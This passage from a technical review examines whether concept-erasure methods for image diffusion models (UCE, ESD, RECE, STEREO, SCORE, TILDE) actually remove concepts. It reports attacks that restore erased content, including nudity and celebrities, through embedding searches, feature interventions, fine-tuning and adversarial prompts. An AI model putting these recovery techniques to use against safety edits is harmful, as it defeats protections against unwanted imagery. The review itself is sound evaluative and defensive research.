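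Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, repeated the noise test, counting only one image per prompt. Across 67 combinations of a concept and an editing method, the test recovered the concept in 4% of images on average. So noise can occasionally reveal residual knowledge, but a user who only increases the randomness will rarely see the unwanted concept.

Lu and colleagues support the noise probe with a sketch of a proof. They treat sampling as a random process and argue that noise gives it some chance of entering any region of half-finished images, including those that resemble the unwanted concept. From there, a remaining trace of the concept can lead to a finished picture of it. The sketch assumes that such a trace exists, so it can explain how noise might expose residual knowledge but can't show that there is any. Its conclusion, that the probability of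 producing the concept is greater than zero, is also very weak, because enough random noise makes this true of almost any picture.

### Can a searched embedding invent a concept?

The 71.2% for searched embeddings is the most striking figure in the table and the one most open to doubt. The probe adapts textual inversion, which finds an embedding that makes the model reproduce a handful of example pictures. People use this to teach a model things it has never seen, such as their own dog, so it may also be able to add churches to a model that no longer contains them.

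Pham and colleagues checked for this with two controls. In the first, they ran the search on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 for four film characters. They found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales in LAION-5B, the large image collection they used as a guide to the model's training data, but few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spiderman 2099. The search did much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099 than for the other two.

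The second control was smaller but cleaner. It compared two diffusion models trained from scratch on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with every zero left out of one model's training data. The search for a zero did worse on the model trained without zeros.

Both controls support reading a successful search as evidence of residual knowledge. The Spiderman 2099 result is especially helpful because the search struggled even though the model had plenty of related material to build him from, including the ordinary Spiderman. If searches could easily assemble a concept from related parts, this one should have succeeded easily.

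Still, Pham and colleagues show only sample pictures, without scores, and "worse" doesn't mean that nothing came back. A particular costume is also harder to match than a garbage truck, which a classifier will accept in many shapes and colours. A model with no concept of garbage trucks could perhaps produce one by combining "truck", "bin" and "hydraulic arm". The digit model can't show whether this happens, because it has learned almost nothing that it could combine into a zero.

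The controls therefore make it likely that most of UCE's 71.2% comes from the model, but they don't measure how much the search contributed. To measure that, someone would have to train a full-sized model on data without garbage trucks and run the same search on it.

The algebra of UCE shows that its relabelling of embeddings is normally reversible, so a successful search can be explained simply as finding an input close to one that undoes the relabelling. ESD-u retrains the drawing layers and has no equally simple explanation, which makes its 31.8% harder to interpret.

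### Looking inside the network

All these probes use only the pictures the model produces. Shi and colleagues also examined the model's internal activations, with a method they call SAE-Audit. SAE stands for sparse autoencoder, a small network that makes activations easier to compare. An activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which are rarely meaningful individually. The autoencoder learns a larger set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few of them. In this audit, at most 32 features were active at any location in the image.

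Shi and colleagues trained the autoencoders on activations from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 only, then used them to read both the unedited and the edited models. They compared pairs of prompts that described the same scene, once with a cat and once with a dog. Let $\mu_N$ be a feature's average difference between the cat and dog versions in the unedited model, and $\mu_E$ the same difference in the edited one. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the feature's persistence is

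$$R = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\mu_N)\,\mu_E}{|\mu_N|},$$

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. A feature with $R$ near 1 responds to cats as strongly as it did before the edit. If $R$ is near 0, the response has vanished or reversed.

They then strengthened a few dozen features during generation, by amounts taken from the unedited model, and checked whether the unwanted concept came back. The prompt and the edited weights stayed the same. As a control, they applied the same amounts to randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if the share of images in which a detector found it was at least 20 percentage points higher than with the random features and the difference was statistically significant.

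The audit covered thirteen concepts and six methods, including UCE, both versions of ESD, SPEED and MACE. In 11 of the 78 combinations, there were too few cases where the unedited model drew the concept and the edited model didn't. Of the other 67, the concept was recovered in 40. Objects and nudity came back in 26 of 28 combinations, but styles, characters and logos in only 14 of 39. For UCE, the count was nine out of thirteen:

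| Category | Images with the unwanted concept after the intervention on UCE's models |
|---|---|
| Objects | Bicycle 100%, fire hydrant 92%, cat 76%, truck 62% |
| Nudity | 59% |
| Styles | Seurat 78%, Van Gogh 15%, Kirchner 6%, Monet 0% |
| Characters and logos | Spider-Man 55%, Stormtrooper 35%, ASICS logo 27%, Pikachu 0% |

The random features produced the concept in 5% of UCE's images at most.

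These figures overstate how well the intervention works. Shi and colleagues had two rules for choosing which layers to work on, and the table uses whichever did better for each combination. One rule recovered 22 of the 67 and the other 37. They had also looked at results on the test scenes while developing the method, and they call the whole set of results exploratory. When they fixed the procedure in advance and tried UCE's cat edit on new scenes, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images (15%, compared with 76% in the table) and in none of the 48 images made with random features. That difference falls short of their own 20-point margin. On Flux, after a closed-form edit to remove the English springer, the intervention succeeded in 11 of 48 images, barely more than the 8 with random features.

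The detector also counted fragments, so some of the "cats" it found were patches of cat fur with no cat. Bicycles received a perfect score, but in those images repeated bicycle frames had replaced the person in the prompt. Human ratings of the cat edit were somewhat more favorable. Three raters judged that 10 of 20 sampled images showed a cat in the right scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

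The low scores for styles don't show that UCE removed them, because a failed intervention rules out only the direction, layers and strength it used. Shi and colleagues also added the whole average difference between the two kinds of prompt, without picking out features, and this brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner for some of the methods.

### Do internal traces predict what comes back?

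Shi and colleagues tried to restore the concept by strengthening either features with high persistence through the edit or features that the edit had suppressed. In almost all of the 67 combinations, the surviving features worked no better than the suppressed ones, and in the few exceptions neither worked well. One might have expected the surviving features to work best, since they seem likely to be the model's residual knowledge of the concept.

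This makes sense, because the surviving features already respond when someone prompts UCE's model for a cat, and no cat appears. Adding more of them therefore does less to bring the cat back than restoring what the edit removed. It also means that traces of a concept inside a model are a poor guide to whether the model will draw it again.

Identifying the features that the edit weakened did not help much in restoring the concept either. In a separate comparison on UCE's cat edit, Shi and colleagues matched the layers and the strength of the intervention and varied only the choice of features. Restoring the weakened features brought back a cat in 8 of 48 images, compared with 21 of 48 for features chosen by an importance score from SAeUron, a method for suppressing concepts. The list of weakened features also changed when the original and edited models received the same half-finished images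 instead of each continuing its own. The new list overlapped with the old one by only about 15%.

Five of the thirteen concepts could be recovered after ESD-u, and nine after UCE. Lu and colleagues' probes put the two methods in the same order, although the probes work quite differently from the recovery test. Recovery seems to depend more on which layers a method leaves untouched than on any particular feature that remains active.

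The intervention still supplies a great deal. The amounts come from the unedited model, and Shi and colleagues found that the intervention could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. In effect, it replaces the signal that the word "cat" used to provide, at a point after the matrices that UCE edited. If a cat then appears, the later layers still respond to that signal. Shi and colleagues don't resolve how much of the cat was stored in those layers and how much came with the signal.

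## Does the concept return after further training?

The probes described so far left the edited weights unchanged, but fine-tuning changes them. People routinely fine-tune released image models by training them further on a few new pictures, to add an art style, a product or their own dog. Most aren't trying to undo an edit and may not know there was one. If fine-tuning brings the unwanted concept back anyway, the edit protects only the copies that nobody fine-tunes.

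### Why ordinary training might undo an edit

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a LessWrong post about language models, gives a general reason to expect a removed concept to return. Most unlearning methods change the weights very little and leave the structure behind an ability in place. Later training can then reconnect an old input to that structure, which is easier than building a new one. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) similarly reports that, in networks with a final classifier, many unlearning methods seem to work mainly because the classifier no longer matches the features it receives, and that simple fine-tuning can bring back what they removed.

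Training on one concept could affect another through cross-attention. A training step on a prompt with embedding $x$ changes the matrix $W$ by a multiple of $g\,x^T$, where $g$ is the direction in which the layer's output should move to fit the picture. The output for the unwanted concept $c$ then moves by the same multiple of $g\,(x\cdot c)$. This shift depends on the overlap between the two embeddings, as the original edit did.

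In the three-dimensional example, the edit without preserved concepts also moved the output for Van Gogh's contemporary from $(0.6,0,-0.8)$ to $(0.05,0.55,-0.8)$. Suppose someone fine-tunes the model on the contemporary's paintings until the layer gives the old output for his name again. The smallest change that does this adds $(0.55,-0.55,0)\,x^T$ to the matrix. Because the two names have an overlap of 0.6, the output for Van Gogh's name goes from $(0.09,0.91,0)$ to $(0.42,0.58,0)$. Van Gogh's share rises from 9% to 42%, even though the training set contains none of his paintings. When an edit damages neighbouring concepts, later training that repairs the damage also partly reverses the edit.

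### Fine-tuning on other concepts

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten other concepts in turn, using 50 generated pictures of each. When the unwanted concept was a golf ball, the ten ranged from golf clubs and driving ranges to yoga mats and piano keyboards. For Van Gogh's style, they included Impressionism and Cubism. To keep golf balls out of the training set, the researchers told the image generator to avoid them where they were likely to appear and used a classifier to discard any picture that still showed one. The pictures therefore contained no golf balls, but some showed related subjects, such as driving ranges.

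The table shows how often a classifier recognised the unwanted concept before and after all this training.

| Unwanted concept | Unedited | ESD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98% | 0% → 54% | 0% → 15% | 1% → 11% |
| Dog | 100% | 18% → 100% | 28% → 49% | 0% → 5% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 0% → 39% | 3% → 24% | 0% → 2% |
| Van Gogh's style | 98% | 8% → 44% | – | 31% → 53% |
| Brad Pitt | 68% | 3% → 54% | 4% → 33% | 4% → 24% |
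| Nudity | 95% | 24% → 73% | 16% → 70% | – |

George and colleagues counted a concept as revived if the classifier's rate reached 30% and the CLIP score came within 0.02 of the unedited model's. They report results for 47 combinations of nine methods and ten concepts. In ten, the edit had already failed by this standard before any fine-tuning. The concept came back in 18 of the other 37. That count may be too low, because it leaves out MACE's nudity edit, where the classifier's rate rose from 16% to 70% but the CLIP score stayed below the threshold.

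George and colleagues tried ESD on eight concepts, and its edits failed for all of them. SalUn retrains the weights that matter most for a concept, but fine-tuning on just one other style undid its edits to three styles. UCE's edits held for Pikachu, three celebrities and the two objects, although Brad Pitt appeared noticeably more often after fine-tuning. Its edits to three styles had failed before fine-tuning began. The abstract of *The Illusion of Unlearning* offers an explanation for the instability of "mapping-based" methods, which redirect one concept to another, but UCE is one of these methods and was among the more stable.

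Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, reached a similar result with seven methods. After removing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. After removing cars, ships and birds, they fine-tuned on about forty pictures of subjects such as trout, roses and lobsters. The last column covers a combined edit against hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, followed by training on harmless prompts. EraseDiff is another method that retrains the model.

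| Method | Celebrities | Cars, ships and birds | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

When Suriyakumar and colleagues used UCE to remove only five or ten celebrities, recognition still averaged no more than 0.4% after fine-tuning. These smaller removals make UCE's celebrity result more credible, because removing 100 celebrities with UCE ruined the model's pictures in other teams' tests, which could itself explain low recognition. They also tested UCE more severely, training all of the weights for 1,000 steps, while for the other methods they mostly trained only a LoRA adapter. UCE hadn't removed much unsafe content, so there was little for fine-tuning to bring back.

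After fine-tuning, a prompt for a permitted object could produce a removed one, such as a car in response to "airplane". UCE, MACE and ESD all had this side effect, which the table doesn't show, in at least one of the object tests.

It's less clear why UCE's edits last longer. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that mapping the unwanted name directly to a broader concept helps. Training only the cross-attention layers, which contain the edited matrices, brought back no more celebrities than training the whole model, so the explanation isn't simply that fine-tuning misses those matrices. Another possibility is that a closed-form edit moves the name's output almost all the way to the safe target, while a trained edit stops sooner and leaves less distance for later training to reverse. These experiments didn't measure those distances.

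Shared wording in the prompts may explain how training on pictures of roses can bring back a removed concept such as cars. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained on "a photo of the rose" and tested with "a photo of the" followed by a removed object. This explanation would be consistent with *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which calls syntax the "hidden driver" of such failures in language models.

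UCE has no clear advantage when the unwanted concept is nudity. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned edited models on pictures of dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees, then used prompts that tend to produce nudity. Depending on the length of training, the share of nude images rose from 17% to between 23% and 27% for UCE, from 6% to between 11% and 15% for ESD-u, and from 5% to between 6% and 10% for RECE, the extension of UCE.

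### Training on the concept itself

Someone who wants the concept back can train on pictures of it. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used two kinds of training aimed at the unwanted concept. After UCE removed ten objects, one at a time, a classifier recognised them in 11.2% of images, down from 74.9%. Further training raised this to 48.8% with the first kind and 58.3% with the second. For ESD, the rate rose from 0.5% to 76.7% with the first and 47.0% with the second. In the case they timed, restoring an object took less than seven minutes.

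Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits suppress concepts without eliminating them. Their figures don't establish this, because one of the two kinds of further training is a standard way to teach a model a new subject. After UCE, this training raised recognition of chain saws to 98.5%, well above the unedited model's 77.3%, so at least some of the result came from the training pictures.

### Making relearning costly

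Gao and colleagues try to prepare a model for such training before its release. Their method, meta-unlearning, simulates someone fine-tuning the model on the unwanted concept, then adjusts the starting weights so that this attempt goes badly. Let $L_F$ be the ordinary training loss on pictures of the unwanted concept and $L_R$ the loss on pictures the model should still be able to make. One simulated step takes the weights $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \tau\nabla L_F(\theta)$, where $\tau$ is the step size. Meta-unlearning then minimises

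$$-L_F(\theta') - \zeta\,\big[L_R(\theta') - L_R(\theta)\big].$$

The first term rewards weights that still do badly on the unwanted concept after the attempt. The second, with strength $\zeta$, rewards weights for which the attempt damages other abilities. For a small step, the objective is approximately

$$-L_F(\theta) + \tau\,\|\nabla L_F(\theta)\|^2 + \tau\zeta\,\nabla L_F(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_R(\theta).$$

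Minimising the squared gradient makes relearning slower. Minimising the dot product makes the two gradients point in opposite directions, so a training step that improves the model's nudes worsens its pictures of related things, which Gao and colleagues call self-destruction. After one step of training a protected model on nudity, the prompt "woman" produced an image with nothing human in it. Women gradually reappeared over the next eleven steps, though image quality stayed fairly low.

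Meta-unlearning also works with closed-form edits. Gao and colleagues first apply UCE or RECE, then train the edited model with the meta-objective. The table gives the share of nude images without and with this second stage. The unedited model's share is 97%. The ESD version here trains the whole denoising network.

| Training after the edit | ESD | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% / 0% | 17% / 1% | 5% / 4% |
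| 50 steps on nudity | 32% / 2% | 37% / 25% | 16% / 7% |
| 300 steps on nudity | 56% / 33% | 37% / 25% | 23% / 13% |
| 300 steps on dogs, houses and so on | 15% / 6% | 27% / 4% | 8% / 6% |

Meta-unlearning delays the return but doesn't prevent it. With UCE, the protected model starts about 15 points lower and is still 11 points lower after 300 steps of fine-tuning on nudity, so most of its advantage comes from removing more nudity before fine-tuning begins. The objective's first term, $-L_F(\theta)$, would do this even without fine-tuning. With RECE, the two versions start almost level and end 9 points apart, which is better evidence that the extra stage slows relearning. The extra stage has only a small effect on ordinary images. For UCE, the FID rose from 17.6 to 19.2 and the CLIP score hardly changed. But it requires gradient training, so the combination loses the closed-form edit's main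 practical advantage.

### Was the knowledge still there?

A concept may come back quickly because the edit never removed the knowledge, or because the model lost it but can easily relearn it from related concepts it still knows. Gao and colleagues give the second explanation some weight, noting that a model that can still draw skin can relearn nudity more easily. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies removal and ease of recovery as separate questions, using two-layer networks whose knowledge researchers can inspect directly in the weights.

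Telling the explanations apart in an image model requires a similar model that has never seen the concept, as the retraining standard does. Both models could then be fine-tuned on the same pictures of the concept to compare how many steps each needs. If the edited model learned much faster, it had probably kept some knowledge, but if both learned equally fast, related knowledge would be enough to explain the speed. Gao and colleagues, Liu and Zhang, and Suriyakumar and colleagues don't include such a model, and nobody appears to have made this comparison for a text-to-image model. Pham and colleagues came closest with a pair of digit models, but they searched for embeddings instead of fine-tuning.

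Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a proof that some return is inevitable even after complete removal, if the fine-tuning gradients overlap with the erased concept. They use a linear model that predicts the noise $\epsilon$ as $Wx_t$ from a noisy image $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. With $P_C$ the projection onto the concept's directions, complete removal means $P_CW = 0$. The part of the training gradient in those directions is then

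$$P_C\nabla L = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;P_C .$$

This is never zero, but it doesn't depend on the fine-tuning pictures. It comes from the added noise and trains the network to predict noise in the erased directions. If the new pictures contain nothing in those directions, the fully trained network removes anything there as noise, which is the opposite of drawing the concept. The weights change, but the proof doesn't show that the concept returns.

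The experiments with other concepts are better evidence that knowledge survived. Forty pictures of trout, roses and lobsters can't teach a model what a car looks like, yet after this training, ESD's model produced the removed objects in 99% of images. Similarly, portraits of ten celebrities don't show which face belongs to an eleventh person's name. Knowing how to draw faces in general doesn't supply that match either, so the edited model must have kept it. The evidence is weaker for nudity, which a model might piece together from bodies and skin. It is also weaker for UCE, whose edits to objects and celebrities mostly survived the same kind of training.

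## Can redirection be strengthened into removal?

After a UCE edit, a search can still find inputs that produce the unwanted concept. An editor could redirect those inputs too and repeat the search until it finds no more, or train the layers that draw the concept until they can no longer draw it.

### RECE: redirecting what the edit missed

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replace the search with a formula. Their method, RECE, starts with an ordinary UCE edit, for example from "nudity" to the empty prompt. Let $c$ be the embedding of "nudity". RECE looks for an embedding $c'$ that gets from the edited matrices what $c$ used to get from the original ones:

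$$\min_{c'}\;\sum_i \|W_i^{new}c' - W_i^{old}c\|^2 + \lambda\|c'\|^2 .$$

The sum runs over all the key and value matrices, and the last term, the regulariser, keeps $c'$ short. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c' = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i W_i^{new\,T}W_i^{new}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{new\,T}W_i^{old}\Big)c .$$

UCE's model generates nudes again when given $c'$ as input. RECE therefore redirects $c'$ to the empty prompt too, computes a new $c'$ for the resulting model, and repeats. Gong and colleagues use three rounds for unsafe content and one for artists' styles. When they ran five rounds on nudity, the new embeddings stopped producing nude images after the third, so further rounds would redirect harmless embeddings and only damage the model.

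Without the regulariser, redirecting $c'$ badly damaged pictures of unrelated things. Gong and colleagues justify the regulariser with a proof that a $c'$ of length zero causes no change to the matrices, but the proof doesn't cover short vectors in general. In the earlier three-dimensional example, a regulariser of $\lambda = 0.1$ shortens $c'$ from 14.9 to 0.64, yet the second edit changes the matrix by 1.20 instead of 0.10. The experiments support the regulariser better than the proof does. As Gong and colleagues raised $\lambda$, ordinary pictures stayed closer to the original model's, and the amount of nudity didn't consistently rise.

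The table gives their results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. UnlearnDiff and P4D search automatically for prompts that defeat an edit, and both need the model's weights. Ring-A-Bell generates such prompts without access to the edited model.

| Measure | Unedited | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts, 4,703 I2P prompts | 646 | 186 | 66 |
| CLIP score, ordinary captions | 31.33 | 31.26 | 30.95 |
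| Successful attacks, UnlearnDiff | – | 79.6% | 65.5% |
| Successful attacks, P4D | – | 80.3% | 64.8% |
| Successful attacks, Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 33.1% | 13.4% |

RECE takes 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 for UCE, and removes much more nudity from images generated from ordinary prompts. But an attacker with access to the weights still succeeds about two thirds of the time. Lu and colleagues later found that RECE improved on UCE much more against adversarial prompts than against other probes.

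The gain is limited partly because $c'$ reproduces only what the concept's name produced before the edit. In 60 images that the unedited model made for "nudity", a detector found 89 exposed female body parts and one male part. RECE's embeddings inherit this bias. On the I2P prompts, RECE reduced exposed female parts from 204 to 8, but male parts only from 56 to 10.

More rounds wouldn't make the edit complete either. Without preserved concepts, each round multiplies the old matrix by another relabelling matrix, and a product of invertible matrices is invertible, so some input still restores the old output. In the three-dimensional example, the input $(11,-10,0)$ restored Van Gogh's old output after one edit. After a second round with the regulariser, that input no longer works, but $(-4.3, 33.5, 0)$ does. RECE can still be useful, because the new input is more than twice as long and a text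 encoder may be less likely to produce anything close to it.

### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Gradient ascent changes the denoising network itself. With $L_F$ the ordinary training loss on pictures of the unwanted concept, each step moves the weights in the direction that raises this loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + s\,\nabla L_F(\theta),$$

where $s$ is the step size. The network gets worse at recovering such pictures from noise. UCE leaves that ability alone and changes only which prompts call on it.

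Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, start by doing the opposite. They fine-tune a copy of the denoising network to draw the unwanted concept better, using an empty caption for every picture. If $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_F$ the fine-tuned ones, the edited weights are

$$\theta = \theta_0 - \alpha\,(\theta_F - \theta_0).$$

The difference in brackets is the task vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. After a single small step of fine-tuning, $\theta_F - \theta_0$ equals $-s\nabla L_F(\theta_0)$, so subtracting it is the same as a step of gradient ascent. The two methods differ after longer training because fine-tuning converges to weights that generate the concept well, which gives the task vector a definite length, while ascent has no natural stopping point. Because the captions are empty, the edit doesn't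 depend on the concept's name.

Pham and colleagues tested this difference on a model small enough to search almost exhaustively, which drew handwritten digits from a "prompt" of eight numbers. They redirected one copy by fine-tuning it to draw the other nine digits when asked for a zero, and removed the zero from another by subtracting a task vector. Then they tried every prompt on a grid, which has 390,625 prompts when each of the eight numbers can take five values. Some of these prompts still made the redirected model draw a zero with very high probability. The task vector lowered the highest probability of a zero on every grid they tried.

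Nobody can try every prompt on Stable Diffusion, so to choose $\alpha$, Pham and colleagues searched the original model for 100 embeddings that produce the unwanted concept, at various distances from its name, and checked which $\alpha$ suppressed them. A moderate $\alpha$ stopped the model from responding to the name, but a search for a new embedding still brought the concept back. A larger $\alpha$ resisted the search but did more damage to unrelated concepts. Leaving some layers unedited reduced the damage, though the best choice of layers varied by concept. Pham and colleagues offer no guarantee against attacks not yet invented, and they don't know how to remove a large number of concepts without a serious loss of quality.

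A model can resist searched embeddings and still retain traces of the concept. When Lu and colleagues blanked out part of *The Starry Night*, a model edited with a task vector against Van Gogh's style still filled the gap with something recognisable.

### STEREO: search first, erase once

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) combines a search for dangerous inputs with training of the denoising network. Its first stage alternates between using ESD's rule to push the network away from the concept and using textual inversion to search for an embedding that brings the concept back. The next round of erasing includes that embedding. Simply adding synonyms to the training wasn't enough, as a search still recovered churches after they had been erased this way.

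Several rounds of this produce a robust but badly damaged model. The second stage therefore uses the embeddings $p_1,\dots,p_K$ from the search in a single round of training, with a safe target $a$ to limit the damage. For one safe target, the network learns to predict

$$\epsilon(\varnothing) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon(a)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big] - \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\epsilon(p_i)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big],$$

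where a frozen copy of the network supplies the predictions on the right. The middle term pulls toward the safe target and the last pushes away from everything the search found. For parachutes, the target prompt is "parachute in the sky". Subtracting the parachute leaves mostly the sky.

Srivatsan and colleagues also tried each half of this rule alone. With only the push, the FID rose from 14.1 to 38.1, a large loss of image quality. With only the pull, which amounts to redirecting each embedding that the search found, attacks still succeeded 86% of the time. This is some of the most direct evidence that redirecting more inputs doesn't by itself remove a concept. The likely reason is that cutting some links between text and images leaves many other embeddings that can still produce the same content, as Karthik Nandakumar, one of the developers, explains in *A two-stage approach for making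 AI image generators safer*, a news article from his university, MBZUAI.

STEREO does resist searched embeddings much better than UCE or RECE. *SuMa* (2025) reports that this comes at the expense of image quality.

### SCORE: independence from the prompt

Two more recent methods start from a definition of successful removal and derive their training from it. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, define it as statistical independence. Let $C$ be 1 if a prompt contains the unwanted concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let $X$ be the image. Their method, SCORE, aims for

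$$P(X\mid C=1) = P(X\mid C=0),$$

so that nobody could tell from a picture whether the prompt contained the concept. An equivalent condition is that the mutual information $I(C;X)$, which measures how much the picture reveals about $C$, is zero.

SCORE trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict $C$ from the picture, and trains the image model to make the discriminator fail. A further loss keeps the image model's noise predictions for neutral prompts close to the original ones. Training changes only the 5% of weights that matter most for making the discriminator fail.

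If the two distributions are equal, the picture contains no information about $C$, and even the best possible discriminator can do no better than chance. The claim that training reaches this point is less well supported, because it assumes an optimal discriminator at every step and relies on general convergence results for adversarial training.

Even perfect independence wouldn't mean the concept was gone. A model that drew a horse for every prompt would satisfy the condition, since its pictures wouldn't depend on the prompt. More realistically, if neutral prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack" sometimes produce horses, independence requires prompts for horses to produce them just as often.

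Fu and colleagues also claim that independence protects against any adversarial prompt. This doesn't follow, because the condition concerns averages over prompts and an attacker needs only one. Suppose one prompt containing "horse" always produces a horse and another always produces a cow. Suppose also that, of two neutral prompts, one always produces a horse and the other a cow. Across these four prompts, horses are equally common with and without the word, so $I(C;X)=0$, but anyone who knows the right prompt can still get a horse every time.

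There is also an error in their bound on how much information remains. With $e^*$ the error rate of the best discriminator, they state that

$$I(C;X)\le\log\frac{1}{1-2e^*}$$

and conclude that leakage vanishes as $e^*$ approaches 0.5. But the right-hand side grows without limit there. At $e^*=0$, where the discriminator is always right and the picture reveals $C$ completely, the formula says that the picture reveals nothing. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, a correct bound is $1-2e^*$ bits, so this part of the argument can be repaired. The argument about adversarial prompts can't.

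Fu and colleagues report strong results for SCORE. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a classifier recognised the removed concept in 0.4% of SCORE's images, compared with 2.4% for MACE and 6.1% for UCE, and SCORE had the best FID in the comparison. Adversarial rephrasings succeeded against SCORE 2.3% of the time and against MACE 25.7% of the time. Without the discriminator, recognition of the concept rose to 8.1%, so the adversarial training seems to help. Fu and colleagues do not report testing SCORE with a search over embeddings or with further training, the tests that exposed weaknesses in other edits. They also acknowledge that new paraphrases may still bring out traces of a removed concept, which is hard to reconcile with their guarantee.

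### TILDE: making unwanted images less likely

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, define removal by what is in the pictures. They assume a function $E(x)\ge 0$, the forget energy, which is high if image $x$ shows the unwanted concept and low otherwise. Among all ways of turning prompts $y$ into images, they want the one closest to the original model whose average energy stays below a limit $\delta$:

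$$\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid y)\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y,\,x\sim p}[E(x)]\le\delta .$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $p_0$ the original model. To solve this, add $\beta$ times the energy to the objective and set the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero. This gives $\log(p/p_0) + \beta E = $ a constant for each prompt, and hence

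$$p(x\mid y) = \frac{p_0(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(y)},$$

where $Z(y)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Images without the concept keep their original proportions, and images with it become rarer whatever the wording of the prompt.

Suppose the factor $e^{-\beta E}$ is 1/100 for pictures of horses and 1 for everything else. A prompt that used to give a horse 1% of the time would now give one about 0.01% of the time. A prompt that used to give a horse 95% of the time would still give one 16% of the time, because the original model made so few other pictures for it. Removing horses from that prompt requires a stronger penalty. TILDE replaces the horse with the kinds of pictures the original model made on the rare occasions when it failed to draw one, rather than with a safe target chosen by an editor.

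To train a model toward this distribution, George and colleagues use a GFlowNet, a method that teaches a network to produce results in proportion to a given weight, instead of always looking for the best one. For each half-finished image $z_t$, a quantity $F_t(z_t)$ represents how likely it is to end as a harmless picture. The new denoising steps should satisfy

$$\frac{p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)}{p_0(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)} = \frac{F_{t-1}(z_{t-1})}{F_t(z_t)} .$$

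Multiplying together all the steps of an image cancels every $F$ except the first and last. If the final $F$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$ and the starting $F$ is the same for all initial noise, the finished images follow the desired distribution.

The proofs therefore establish what the target distribution looks like and that perfect training would reach it, but not that the trained model does. George and colleagues approximate $F$ with a learned correction, train only a LoRA adapter on the attention layers, and use 30 prompts per concept. As a practical energy function, they use CLIP's similarity between the image and the concept's name, with no penalty below a threshold. When they removed the threshold from an edit against Pikachu, only 8% of the images for related concepts were still correct, compared with 76% for the full method.

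They tested eleven objects, characters and styles on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a vision-language model other than CLIP as the judge. This is a sensible precaution, since CLIP supplied the training signal. Each cell gives how often the unwanted concept was absent, then how often related concepts were still recognisable.

| Method | Objects | Characters | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 77% / 58% | 98% / 23% | 70% / 71% |
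| UCE | 62% / 87% | 92% / 57% | 29% / 93% |
| Kumari and colleagues | 61% / 91% | 97% / 59% | 86% / 72% |
| TILDE | 97% / 72% | 99% / 64% | 88% / 76% |

Of the four methods, TILDE removes each kind of concept most thoroughly. It also preserves related characters best. UCE and Kumari and colleagues' method preserve related objects better than TILDE does, but they remove far fewer unwanted objects. The comparison with MACE looks less reliable because MACE's settings may have been unsuitable. MACE left only 3% of related styles recognisable here, whereas its developers found that removing 100 artists hardly affected others.

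These scores come from ordinary prompts not used in training. They show that TILDE generalises to new wordings, but not how it would respond to an embedding found by search or to fine-tuning. An objective that rewards only the output images can still produce a network that avoids the concept without removing it.

### Does redirection always leave the concept behind?

These methods suggest that an edit that redirects a finite number of inputs leaves the image-making part of the network in place, so other inputs can still reach the concept. Weakening that part would solve the problem, but it would also harm related abilities because the same part contributes to other pictures.

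Closed-form edits to cross-attention leave the image-making part of the model unchanged, and searches have found embeddings that still make it generate the unwanted concept. STEREO's experiment and the digit model show the same weakness when redirection is done by training.

Redirecting a finite set of embeddings can cover infinitely many inputs, so redirection need not always fail. For example, a matrix that redirects ten independent embeddings exactly also redirects every linear combination of them. *SuMa* applies this by mapping a whole subspace for the unwanted concept onto a nearby one, so that "garbage truck" produces a semi-trailer truck. It reports resisting attacks about as well as STEREO. An edit could go further by acting on the matrices' outputs, as CASE does. If it removed a direction there completely, no input could restore it. This might stop every prompt from producing the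 concept, but it would also affect any other concept that uses the same direction.

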